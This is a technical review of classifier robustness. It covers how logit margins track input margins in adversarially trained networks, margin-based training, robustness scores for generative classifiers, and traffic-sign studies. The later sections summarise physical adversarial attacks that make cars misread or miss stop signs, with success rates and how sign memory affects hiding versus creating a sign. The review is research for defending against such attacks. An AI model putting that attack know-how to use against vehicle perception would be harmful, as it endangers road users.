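People use a classifier's confidence to judge whether a label is correct, how often labels with that score are correct, and how small a perturbation would change the label. A score that works for one of these purposes may fail for another. In most adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered by an attack, the logit margin identifies fragile images well. In a few, it identifies them poorly, and engineers have to attack the network to find out whether its margin is reliable.

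### Correct, calibrated and stable

In Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on GoogLeNet, the network labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with a probability of 57.7% and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%. The wrong label had a logit margin of at least ln(99.3/0.7), or 4.95, since the other classes shared only 0.7%. The right label's margin could have been as low as 0.31. A system that questioned only labels with a probability of 90% or less would have questioned the right label but not the wrong one.

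A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. To check this, engineers group labelled test images by the classifier's top probability and compare each group's average top probability with its accuracy. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) explain in *Robustness quantification* that if the classifier's probabilities were exactly those of the data it meets in use, the top probability would be the chance that the predicted label is correct. In practice, the classifier learns from a limited training set and the data may change afterwards, so its top probability can differ considerably from that chance.

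Calibration describes groups of images, so the panda alone doesn't show that GoogLeNet was badly calibrated. Even a calibrated classifier is wrong on 7 of every 1,000 images that get a probability of 99.3%. But this rate holds only for images like those in the calibration test. An attacker who alters every image can make nearly all of the labels given 99.3% probability wrong.

A calibrated classifier can also be fragile. In a made-up example, a classifier gives a top probability of 0.90 to each of 1,000 photographs of road signs and labels 900 of them correctly. It is perfectly calibrated on these photographs, whether its labels change when pixel values shift by 1/255 or only when they shift by 50/255. Rescaling the logits can correct calibration, but it doesn't change how much noise it takes to flip each label.

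A stable label can still be wrong. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a fragility score can't be used to detect errors, because a fragile image may lie on either side of the decision boundary. Checking fragility requires an attack or a proof, but not the true labels needed to check correctness or calibration.

### Margin consistency

To find fragile images without attacking each one, we need a score that puts images in the same order as their input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the logit margin does this. For every pair of images $x_1$ and $x_2$,

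$$d_{in}(x_1) \le d_{in}(x_2) \iff d_{out}(x_1) \le d_{out}(x_2)$$

where $d_{in}$ is the input margin and $d_{out}$ the logit margin. The two don't have to be proportional, as long as the image that is further from the decision boundary always has the larger lead.

For a given perturbation size ε, an image is fragile if its input margin is at most ε. We want a threshold λ such that the fragile images are exactly those with a logit margin of at most λ. Ngnawé and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists for every ε, in any finite set of images, if and only if the network is margin-consistent.

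The proof has two directions. In one, the network is assumed to be margin-consistent, and λ can be set to the logit margin of the fragile image with the largest input margin. Every other fragile image has an input margin no larger than this one, so its logit margin is at most λ. Every robust image has a larger input margin, so its logit margin is above λ.

Conversely, suppose the two margins rank one pair of images in opposite orders. In a constructed example, image A has an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 2, while image B has an input margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3. At ε = 0.02, B is fragile and A is robust. Any logit-margin threshold that catches B must be at least 3, so it also catches A. One such pair therefore rules out perfect separation at that ε.

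No real network meets the definition for every pair of images, but the Kendall rank correlation measures how close a network comes. It is the share of pairs in the same order under both margins minus the share in opposite orders, so it is 1 for a margin-consistent network and about 0 if the margins are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.85 means that 92.5% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.28 means that 64% are.

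A network's logit margins can put some pairs of images in the wrong order and still be useful as a warning at a particular ε. If both images in a pair are fragile at that ε, or both are robust, their order doesn't affect the warning.

### How closely trained networks come to it

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. For each network, they estimated the input margin of all 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They measured perturbations by the largest pixel change and called an image fragile if its estimated margin was at most 8/255.

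An attack gives only an upper limit on the input margin, so the margin estimates were checked against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The share of images that a network classified correctly with an estimated margin above 8/255 differed from the network's accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

They then chose the lowest logit-margin threshold that flagged 95% of the fragile images and counted the robust images it also flagged.

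| Networks | Rank correlation | Chance that a fragile image has the smaller logit margin | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | 0.28 | 67% | 82.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | 0.43 | 83% | 83.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 17 others | 0.68 to 0.82 | 93% to 98% | 13.3% to 32.8% |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 94% to 98% | 12.4% to 30.4% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | 0.63 to 0.78 | 91% to 96% | 24.9% to 36.5% |

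*Results from Ngnawé and colleagues. The third column compares a random fragile image with a random robust one. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 images and a limit of 4/255.*

Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of 1,000 photographs are fragile. With either threshold, the system catches 380 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 12.4%, it also flags 74 of the 600 robust photographs, so 84% of its warnings are correct. At a rate of 82.6%, it flags 496 robust photographs, and only 43% of its warnings are correct. Flagging the same total of 876 photographs at random would catch about 350 fragile ones.

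Xu and colleagues' network has a better rank correlation than Ding and colleagues' network but a slightly higher false-alarm rate. Its fragile images usually have smaller logit margins than its robust ones, but some must have large margins, because a threshold high enough to catch 95% of fragile images also flags most robust ones. In a safety application, those few confident but fragile images may matter more than how well the margin ranks images on average.

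A network's robustness doesn't determine how well its logit margin identifies fragile decisions. Xu and colleagues' network correctly classified 63.9% of attacked images, one of the highest figures for CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-100 network with only 19% accuracy under attack had a rank correlation of 0.83.

Both networks with weak correlations came from training methods designed to enlarge input margins directly. Such training might weaken the correlation between the distance in pixels and the lead in logits, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a network of the same family trained for the Euclidean norm in the same study had a correlation of 0.66. The nine other Euclidean networks had correlations of up to 0.80.

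Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the layers before the last one stretch distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in directions toward the boundary. In the flip-point formula, the fastest closing rates would then be similar for all images, so ranking images by their leads would also rank them by their distances to the boundary. Their measurements fit this idea, since the input margin correlated across images with the distance that the smallest successful perturbation covers in feature space, and that distance correlated with the logit margin.

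Unequal spacing between the weights of different classes mattered little. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 for Ding and colleagues' network, and by 0.02 or less for most other networks.

### Learning a better score

Even when a network's logit margin is a poor guide to how far an image is from the decision boundary, its features may still indicate that distance. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a second, small network to estimate the distance from the features. It passes them through five layers of 512 units and returns a single number, the learned score. They attacked 5,000 images to estimate their input margins. They then trained the small network on 4,000 of these images by minimising the squared error between the score and the estimated margin, and kept the other 1,000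 for validation.

The learned score raised the rank correlation from 0.28 to 0.57 for Ding and colleagues' network and from 0.43 to 0.62 for Xu and colleagues' network. At 95% detection, false alarms fell from 82.6% to 51.1% for the first network and from 83.4% to 33.0% for the second. So the features contain information about the distance that the logit margin doesn't contain. But the score would still flag about half of the first network's robust images, and neither network reached the correlations that most networks have without any extra training.

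When a network's logit margin is reliable, researchers can estimate its accuracy under attack by attacking a few hundred images instead of many thousands. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked a random sample of test images and found the logit-margin threshold that best reproduced the network's accuracy under attack on that sample. They then counted how many of all 10,000 test images the network classified correctly with a margin above the threshold. With 300 attacked images, the average error was below two percentage points for most networks. In a strongly margin-consistent network, the logit margin also showed which classes were most fragile, but in a weakly consistent one its reliability varied a lot from class to class.

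### Where the logit margin fails as a warning

All these results come from networks with adversarial training. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images only, and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 0%. For such a network, practically every image is fragile at that perturbation size, so no threshold can separate fragile images from robust ones. Its confidence margins might still rank images by their tiny input margins, but Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test this and doubt that those distances mean much.

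The threshold also differs between networks. To detect 95% of fragile images, Ngnawé and colleagues needed a logit margin threshold of 1.20 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 for another. An image with a margin of 5 would therefore be considered safe in the first network but flagged as fragile in the second. An engineer has to set the threshold by attacking a sample of images before using the score, and repeat this after retraining.

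An attacker who knows about the warning could aim for a perturbed image with a large margin. Ngnawé and colleagues found that, for every network they list, at least 99% of the adversarial images produced by FAB had logit margins below the detection threshold, usually far below it. But FAB looks for the smallest successful perturbation, so it stops just past the boundary, where the margin is small. An attack that continues further into the new class can increase the margin, as the 99.3% confidence in "gibbon" shows. Ngnawé and colleagues leave attacks designed to defeat the score to future research.

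The test images also came from the same collections as the training images. Fog, a different camera or a foreign sign design could change the relationship between the two margins, and the study did not cover such shifts. Long training could also weaken the relationship. When training continues well after a network fits all its training images, the features of each class tend to move towards a single point. Differences between features carry the information about distance, so Ngnawé and colleagues warn that some of that information may disappear.

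Asante and colleagues object more generally to any score computed only from the original input. They prove that for any margin and any slope, some classifier has both at the same image. In their two-class example, moving a distance t in some direction changes the first logit to A − nt, while the second stays at 0. The margin at the starting point is A and the slope is n, and A and n can be chosen independently.

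By the flip-point formula, the label in this example changes at a distance of A/n. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the top probability is 0.99995, yet the label changes at a distance of only 0.01. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the margin alone, but it doesn't show how often trained networks are this confident so close to a label change. Ding and colleagues' network suggests that this sometimes happens, but the other correlations suggest that adversarial training usually prevents it.

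### Choosing training images by margin

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it runs a multi-step attack on every training image, repeatedly throughout training. Engineers can save time by attacking only part of each batch. One way to choose that part is to take the images with the lowest true-class margins. Asante and colleagues compared this method with random selection and with a stability score of their own.

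The stability score measures how much the logits change when an image is altered in ways that keep its class, such as shifting it, flipping it horizontally or erasing a part. It is the change in the list of logits divided by the change in pixel values. The score therefore estimates how fast the logits change, but it doesn't account for the size of the top class's lead. The images with the highest scores are attacked.

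| Images attacked during training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.9% | 36.1% | 14.2% | 8.8% |
| 20%, at random | 91.8% | 32.0% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| 20%, by margin | 91.6% | 31.9% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| 20%, by stability score | 93.5% | 38.5% | 18.3% | 12.9% |

*Accuracy on attacked test images, from Asante and colleagues. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and Tiny-ImageNet of small photographs in 200 classes. Averages of three runs.*

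Choosing images by margin beat random choice only on CIFAR-100 and did worse than random choice on Tiny-ImageNet. It was also slower than attacking every image on CIFAR-10, where training took 100 minutes instead of 19. Computing a margin takes only one run of the network, so the extra time probably comes from how the selection method works or from the code.

These figures have limitations. The CIFAR-10 network that Asante and colleagues trained only on clean images classified 83.5% of them correctly, far below the 95% of the ordinary network in Ford and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking of the methods might change with longer training or better networks. They also used only one type of attack in the evaluation. The theory behind the stability score assumes that the altered image is very close to the original, but flipping a photograph or erasing part of it changes many pixels by large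 amounts, so the score measures more than sensitivity to small perturbations.

The results don't contradict those of Ngnawé and colleagues, who measured margins in fully trained networks. Margins measured during training come from a network that is not yet robust. The images with the smallest margins may be hard to classify even without an attack, in which case the network learns little from attacks on them. Dividing the margin by the stability score would approximate a flip point better than either quantity alone, but Asante and colleagues did not include that ratio in their comparison.

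### Weighting training examples by margin

*FragileFlow* uses the margin to weight examples instead of selecting them. It trains models to answer multiple-choice questions or classify images, and adds a penalty for answers that are correct but close to flipping. The weight of an example with true-class margin m is

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(m - \gamma)/\kappa}}$$

where γ is a safety buffer and κ determines how gradually the weight changes around it. An example whose margin equals γ gets a weight of one half. Wrong answers and narrow leads get a weight near 1, and large leads get a weight near 0.

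The method multiplies this weight by the probability assigned to each wrong class. In the constructed stop-sign example, with γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the wrong classes have a total probability of 0.16 on the clean photograph and the weight is 0.12, so they add only 0.02 to the penalty. At noise strength 2, the label is still correct, but the margin has fallen to 1.0 and the contribution has already risen to 0.20. At strength 4, the label is wrong and the contribution is 0.76.

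The average contributions go in a table with one column for each true class and one row for each wrong class. Two numbers summarise the table. The largest column total identifies the class that loses the most probability when its lead is small. The spectral norm (the largest factor by which multiplying by the table can lengthen a vector) tends to be large when several classes lose probability to the same rivals. Training penalises the spectral norm, along with changes in the output when the input or the model's weights change slightly.

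Margins have different scales in different models, so γ is set for each model. It is the 25th percentile of the model's margins on separate perturbed examples, so about a quarter of those examples fall inside the buffer.

The tests covered three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, two sets of multiple-choice questions and three existing training methods. Each of the 18 combinations was run with and without the penalty. The perturbations were typing errors, distracting text and changes of format. Adding the penalty lowered both summary numbers in all 18 comparisons. This is weak evidence of robustness because training directly minimises one of the numbers and the other is closely related to it.

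Accuracy is a more independent test. On perturbed questions, accuracy for the answer option the model handled worst rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the average change across all 18 was a gain of 2.7 percentage points. Most of the increases were smaller than the spread across the three training runs, but that spread may overstate the uncertainty because the runs with and without the penalty used the same random seeds. The largest gain was from 26.7% to 36.1%, for Mistral-7B with a method that had otherwise done badly. Accuracy on clean questions changed little.

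*FragileFlow* also reports tests on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 1/255. The penalty again lowered both summary numbers but barely changed accuracy on the worst class, which stayed at 0% on a set of textures, rose from 0% to 0.33% on photographs of pets, and stayed at about 5% on a set of everyday objects. A model can therefore put less probability on wrong answers near the boundary and still misclassify every attacked image of some class.

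### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A classifier can keep the predictions with the highest scores and refer the rest to a person. The usual test sorts labelled cases by a score, rejects those that look most doubtful and measures accuracy on the rest. If the score is good at finding errors, accuracy rises as the classifier rejects more cases.

A system might refer cases to a person because the classifier may be wrong or because somebody could easily change its answer. These two purposes need different thresholds, the first set using labelled examples and the second using attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest checking images with small margins with a longer attack or a formal proof instead of referring them to a person.

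Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, ran the rejection test on 11 benchmark datasets. They studied generative classifiers, which learn a probability for every combination of class and features and choose the most probable class for the features they are given. Naive Bayes, the simplest kind, assumes the features are independent within each class. A generative forest combines many decision trees into one probability distribution.

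One study compared ordinary confidence scores with "robustness quantification", which measures how much the classifier's learned probabilities could change before the predicted label changes. This method keeps the input fixed and varies the classifier, as different training data might have done, whereas the flip point and the input margin vary the input.

The simplest version of this score, from their 2025 paper, has an exact formula. Replace a share ε of the learned distribution with any other distribution. The label changes soonest if the replacement puts all its probability on the runner-up together with the observed features. If the joint probabilities of the top class and the runner-up with those features are $p_1$ and $p_2$, they become $(1-\varepsilon)p_1$ and $(1-\varepsilon)p_2 + \varepsilon$, and the two are equal when

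$$\varepsilon = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{1 + p_1 - p_2}$$

This score is also a margin, but between joint probabilities. A joint probability is the class probability for the given features multiplied by the probability of those features occurring. Suppose two inputs both have a probability gap of 0.80, but one has features that occur in 10% of cases and the other has features that occur in 0.1%. The joint gaps are 0.08 and 0.0008, and the scores are 0.074 and 0.0008. The confidence is the same, but the decision is about ninety times less robust on the unusual input, where the classifier probably had few examples to learn from.

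In the 2025 paper, Detavernier and De Bock tested this score and a second version, which alters each component of a naive Bayes classifier separately. They generated data with 72 possible combinations of features and trained on 25, 50 or 100 examples, sometimes drawn from a different distribution than the test data. Both robustness scores identified reliable predictions about as well as ordinary uncertainty scores when the training set was larger and the distribution hadn't shifted. They did better than the uncertainty scores when there were few examples or the distribution had shifted, and their performance dropped considerably only when the training set was smallest and the shift was largest. Because the data was artificial, the size of the advantage may not carry over to real applications.

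The 2026 tests used established datasets and three ways of altering the probabilities. For the generative forests, the choice of score made a large difference when the classifier rejected most cases:

| Cases rejected | Robustness scores | Confidence of one model | Scores from retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.8% to 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% to 84.1% |
| 25% | 86.2% to 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.7% to 86.5% |
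| 75% | 89.7% to 89.8% | 84.2% | 87.3% to 89.9% |
| 90% | 90.2% to 90.5% | 81.4% to 81.5% | 86.8% to 91.7% |

*Accuracy of generative forests on the remaining cases, averaged over 11 datasets, from Detavernier and De Bock. The middle column covers the top probability, the margin and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.*

Rejecting the predictions in which a single forest had the least confidence lowered accuracy on the rest, from about 85% when 25% were rejected to 81% when 90% were. The most confident tenth of predictions was therefore less reliable than the most confident three quarters. A system that decided only that tenth and referred the other cases would be wrong on more than 18% of its decisions, compared with about 10% if it chose which cases to decide by a robustness score.

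The best result at 90% rejection, 91.7%, came from retraining the forest on random resamples of the data and measuring how much the resulting models disagreed. The robustness scores came close to that result with less computation and without access to the training data.

For naive Bayes classifiers, the choice of score mattered much less. When 90% of cases were rejected, accuracy on the rest was between 91.7% and 93.1% with the robustness scores and between 91.4% and 91.9% with the confidence scores of one model. Detavernier and De Bock don't name a best score, because the ranking depends on the classifier and on how many cases it rejects.

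The tests measure accuracy only on the cases that the classifier keeps, so the benefit of referral also depends on how well people judge the cases it refers. The robustness scores do not transfer directly to the image networks in the earlier tests, because the scores compare joint probabilities of class and input. A softmax network gives only the probability of each class for a given photograph, not the probability of the photograph itself. Even if large errors in the classifier's probabilities would not change a label, a small adversarial perturbation of the input still could.

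## What tests on stop signs and other traffic signs show

The constructed stop sign keeps its label until noise strength 3, by which point its probability has fallen from 0.84 to 0.41. Tests on real traffic signs mostly measure how many signs a classifier gets right at each level of disturbance, not the probability it gives to any one sign. Accuracy over thousands of images can fall gradually even though each label flips at a single strength, because that strength differs between images.

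### Signs in blur, darkness, rain and dirt

For *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) used videos of Belgian streets that contained 14 types of sign, including stop signs. They added 12 kinds of disturbance at five levels each with video-effects software, then cropped the images to the signs. They trained seven simple classifiers, one of them a small neural network, on 7,292 undisturbed images and tested them on 3,334 images for each combination of disturbance and level.

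| Disturbance | Loss of accuracy | Shape of the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Codec error | at least 30% at level 1, at least 46% at level 5 | abrupt |
| Lens blur, Gaussian blur, overexposure | at least 27% at severe levels | fairly even |
| Rain | no figure given | steepest at level 1 for most methods |
| Noise | no figure given | fairly even for the neural network |
| Loss of colour | at least 10% at severe levels for methods that use colour | flat for methods that use only brightness |
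| Darkening | a few percent at most | almost flat |

*Results from Temel and colleagues (2017).*

The decline is abrupt when even the mildest level hides or moves part of the sign. Codec errors, which are faults in video compression, shift parts of the picture and may move some of the sign outside the crop. Rain covers much of the sign from level 1, whereas blur removes detail gradually. The effect of dirt on the lens doesn't follow a regular curve, because the specks added at each level don't always land on the sign.

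Darkening an image changes nearly every pixel, often by a large amount, but it hardly affects accuracy because all seven classifiers rescale each image's brightness first, which undoes most of the change. In the flip-point formula, the closing rates for darkening would be close to zero, so even a large perturbation would barely reduce the lead.

The levels are not equal steps, so the shape of any curve plotted against them is hard to interpret. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019) report in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* that they set the levels by eye. Level 1 has no visible effect on the signs, and level 5 makes small or distant signs nearly impossible to see. For noise, the software settings were 20, 40, 60, 70 and 71, so accuracy could hardly change between the last two levels.

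The 2019 study tested detection, in which a program must find each sign in a whole video frame before classifying it. It averaged the results of the two best algorithms from a 2017 competition. On undisturbed video, precision (the share of reported signs that are correct) was 0.50 and recall (the share of signs present that the program finds) was 0.18. Severe disturbances lowered precision by 29% and recall by 68% on average, although another summary in the paper gives 20% and 65%.

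Noise left precision at 0.50 but lowered recall from 0.18 to 0.07. The algorithms reported far fewer signs, but about half of their reports were still correct. A missed sign has no top class or runner-up, so a confidence margin can't be used to detect this failure. These algorithms missed most signs even on clean video, so their results are little evidence of how well current detectors cope with noise.

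The same disturbance can also affect two algorithms very differently. Removing colour reduced one algorithm's recall from 0.29 to zero, while the other's stayed at 0.07. We can't predict the damage from a disturbance's frequency pattern (how much of it is coarse and how much is fine detail) either. Overexposure and darkening had almost the same pattern, but overexposure lowered average recall by 92% and darkening by 41%.

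Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, found a more gradual decline. They inserted 24 prohibitory and warning pictograms, none of them a stop sign, into photographs of real signs. They added one of ten corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, blur or rain, to each image and then lowered the resolution to imitate distance. Higher levels lowered the resolution further but did not make the corruption stronger.

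| Pictograms | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| Proposed new Austrian | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| German | 99.7% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 94.9% |

*Accuracy from Maletzky and colleagues, averaged over three runs.*

Maletzky and colleagues trained a separate network for each resolution level, so the table shows how well a network can learn to read signs at that level, not how fast a single network fails as the resolution drops. When they trained one network on all levels together, the decline was smaller or even reversed.

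Changing the design of the signs reduced accuracy far more than lowering the resolution. Networks trained on the current Austrian pictograms classified only 68.2% of the proposed new ones correctly at the mildest level and 71.3% at the most severe. Networks trained on German pictograms recognised only 1.1% of the current Austrian signs for trucks with trailers. Engineers therefore can't assume that robustness measured on one country's signs will hold for another's.

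These three studies report accuracy or detection rates but no class probabilities, so they show how often a disturbance causes errors but not how the margins shrink beforehand.

### A stop sign's confidence in snow and at an angle

Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Real-Life Traffic Sign Alteration on YOLOv7*, plotted confidence for a single type of sign against snow cover and viewing angle, rather than noise strength. They trained YOLOv7, a detector that finds and classifies objects in one pass, on four classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs, pedestrian crossings and traffic lights.

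The detector recognised a stop sign with high confidence even when the sign was turned more than 45 degrees away from the camera, and began to fail only beyond about 70 degrees. This may be partly because a flat sign keeps 71% of its apparent width at 45 degrees but only 34% at 70.

Confidence also fell as snow-like patches covered more of the sign, but their position mattered too. Patches over the top of the octagon could make the detector miss the sign, while the same amount at the bottom did not. A curve of confidence against the percentage covered therefore applies only to one way of covering the sign, just as a flip point applies only to one noise pattern.

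A detector's confidence differs from the softmax probability in the constructed example. YOLO scores both whether a region contains an object and which class the object belongs to, and normally multiplies the two scores to get a confidence. It then discards regions whose confidence is below a chosen cutoff. A stop sign can therefore go undetected even when no other class scores higher, and the noise strength at which this happens depends on the cutoff.

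High confidence didn't always mean the object was a real stop sign. Riya and colleagues found that YOLOv7 classified a green octagon with the word "STOP" and red octagons with the letters "KFC" as stop signs with more than 80% confidence. The detector had learned only four classes, so even a stop-sign score far above the other three would be weak evidence that the object was a stop sign.

The evidence is limited. The test set contained only nine stop signs, on which the detector had nearly perfect precision and recall, and the results for snow and angle come from individual examples. These examples show that confidence can stay high over a wide range and then drop quickly, but the 70-degree limit may not apply to other signs or detectors.

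### Errors that occur a few times in a million

Ordinary noise tests can miss errors that are rare but still matter over many hours of driving. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, estimated the rate of such errors for MicronNet, a classifier that is right on 98.7% of images in a standard German traffic sign collection. They took one correctly classified image from each class and added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to every pixel. They estimated that MicronNet misclassifies about two in a million of these noisy images.

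Of 100,000 noisy images drawn in the ordinary way, only one was misclassified, which is far too few for a reliable estimate. Arief and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws more noise patterns from the regions that cause errors and then corrects for having done so:

1. Train a small network to predict which inputs the classifier gets wrong.
2. Find the noise patterns that are most likely to occur among those predicted to cause an error.
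3. Draw new noise around these patterns and run the classifier on the results.
4. Weight each error by how likely its noise pattern is under the original noise, compared with the new sampling.

By their calculation, this took about 419,000 samples to bring the relative error down to 10%, compared with 18.2 million for ordinary sampling.

The rate of two in a million is still rough. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed errors, and 100 errors in 18.2 million samples would be a rate of 5.5 in a million. The search for likely errors also stopped after 72 hours with 100 of a much larger number of patterns. If it missed an important region, the true rate could be higher. Two more cautious versions of the method, which aim for an upper limit, gave rates about 10 and 14 times as high.

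Such a low error rate doesn't rule out an attack. If the boundary were flat, two errors in a million would put it 4.6σ away, which is about a twelfth of the typical length of the noise on a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known attack on a physical sign in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, photographed it from various distances and angles, and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a speed-limit sign in all of the photographs and 84.8% of the video frames. The classification of the constructed stop sign also changes to a speed-limit sign, but random noise causes the change.

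In 2017, Lu and colleagues objected that an early version of this work gave the classifier images already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first. Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the altered signs as stop signs when Lu and colleagues tested them on images of those signs. In 2019, Temel and colleagues cited Lu and colleagues for the view that adversarial examples deceive sign detectors only in limited situations.

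Members of the sticker group replied with tests on detectors. In 2018, Song, Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs so that YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN failed to detect them in a laboratory and outdoors, as Riya and colleagues describe. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reproduced the group's attack in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* and measured a success rate of 60.5%, compared with the reported 63.5%.

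Lu and colleagues were therefore right that an attack that fools a classifier on cropped images doesn't necessarily fool a detector. But the later tests show that attacks designed for detectors can fool them. Neither set of experiments establishes what would happen in a production car, which usually runs software that the attacker can't inspect.

### Commercial systems and the memory of a sign

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car system under real driving conditions. This showed that such an attack was possible, but we can't judge how common the weakness is from a single system.

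Wang and colleagues tested four vehicle models from the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They used attacks developed on publicly available detectors to alter stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs so that the cars would not detect them. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, detector and vehicle, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. But some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car.

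One likely reason for the low rate is that once a commercial system detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed the sign or no longer needs to react to it. Ordinary object tracking, by contrast, typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a system, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, one success is enough. Suppose that there are n such moments and that the attack succeeds at each with probability q, independently of the others. The chances of success are then

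$$P(\text{hide}) = q^n, \qquad P(\text{create}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If an attack succeeds 63.5% of the time at each of ten moments, it would hide the sign throughout only about 1% of the time but would almost always create a false one. Real video frames resemble their neighbours, so successes and failures come in runs and the actual gap between these two rates is smaller. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with reported success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time once memory was taken into account, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

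Memory also changes the effect of random noise. A program would find a given sign in at least one of ten independent frames 52% of the time if its recall were 0.07, the average under noise in the 2019 detection study. But if noise makes the car read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in an early frame, the system may store the wrong type. Which will happen can't be predicted from the margin in a single frame, because it depends on the other frames and on the rules for storing and replacing a detection.

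### When some mistakes cost more than others

A confidence margin treats every rival class alike, although mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is much more dangerous than the reverse. *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Kamale and colleagues, 2023) includes the cost of each error when choosing a label. Its table lists a cost in euros for each confusion, based on estimated costs of traffic violations, such as fines and vehicle damage.

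We can see the effect in the constructed stop-sign example. Suppose that missing a stop sign costs 20 and any other mistake costs 1. The system then chooses the label with the lowest expected cost, which is each possible mistake's cost multiplied by its probability. Choosing "speed limit" has an expected cost of 20 times the stop probability plus the yield probability. Choosing "stop" costs the yield probability plus the speed-limit probability. The system therefore switches to "speed limit" only when

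$$p_{\text{speed limit}} > 20\,p_{\text{stop}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad z_{\text{speed limit}} - z_{\text{stop}} > \ln 20 \approx 3.0$$

The "speed limit" label starts three logits behind "stop" and gains one logit per unit of noise, so the decision changes at strength 3. Favoring "stop" by a further three logits raises that to 6, but it also makes the car stop for some real speed-limit signs.

Temperature now affects the noise strength at which the label changes, although it had no effect when the highest score decided the label. At a temperature of 2, speed limit starts 1.5 logits behind and gains only half a logit per unit of noise, but it still needs a lead of 3.0, so the label changes at strength 9. A system that weighs how bad each error is therefore needs calibrated probabilities, because overconfidence makes it switch from the stop label at too low a noise strength.

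Liu and colleagues also look at how the class probabilities vary over several noisy images. For each possible label, they estimate how likely each class is to have the highest probability and calculate the average loss in the worst 10% of cases. The system chooses the label with the lowest average loss.

In a test on ten types of German sign with simulated noise and loss of resolution, the method led to the correct driving action nearly 20% more often than choosing the class with the highest probability. Results were scored by action instead of label, so confusing two signs that both call for caution wasn't an error. When images were poor, the method often chose the construction sign, whose action is to slow down and take care.

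The method can also combine evidence as a car approaches a sign. In the simulation, resolution rose and noise fell over six time intervals, and the system averaged the costs with more weight on recent images. It acted only when the cost of the best label fell below €10,000. A lower limit makes the car wait for clearer images but leaves less time to brake. This is a reasonable way to use uncertain predictions, but the 20% figure depends on the chosen costs and on noise the researchers added to still images.

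### Combining several classifiers

Different networks often make different mistakes, so combining them can prevent some dangerous confusions. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined the image networks AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. Unlike randomized smoothing, this method runs all three networks on the same image and does not prove a certified radius.

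Researchers divided mistakes on German signs into three levels of severity. Confusing a stop sign with a 60 km/h speed-limit sign counts as severe, while reading a pedestrian crossing as a school crossing counts as harmless. Their best method adds up the class probabilities from three networks, giving more weight to those that made fewer dangerous mistakes on a separate set of images. The weights were 0.57 for EfficientNetB0, 0.30 for VGG16 and 0.13 for AlexNet.

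| Images | System | Accuracy | Severe mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, first test | EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.1% | 17 |
| Clean, first test | Three networks, weighted | 98.4% | 11 |
| Clean, second test | EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.2% | 16 |
| Clean, second test | Three networks, weighted | 98.4% | 14 |
| Attacked, limit 0.03 | EfficientNetB0 alone | 55.5% | 118 |
| Attacked, limit 0.03 | Three networks, weighted | 62.2% | 48 |
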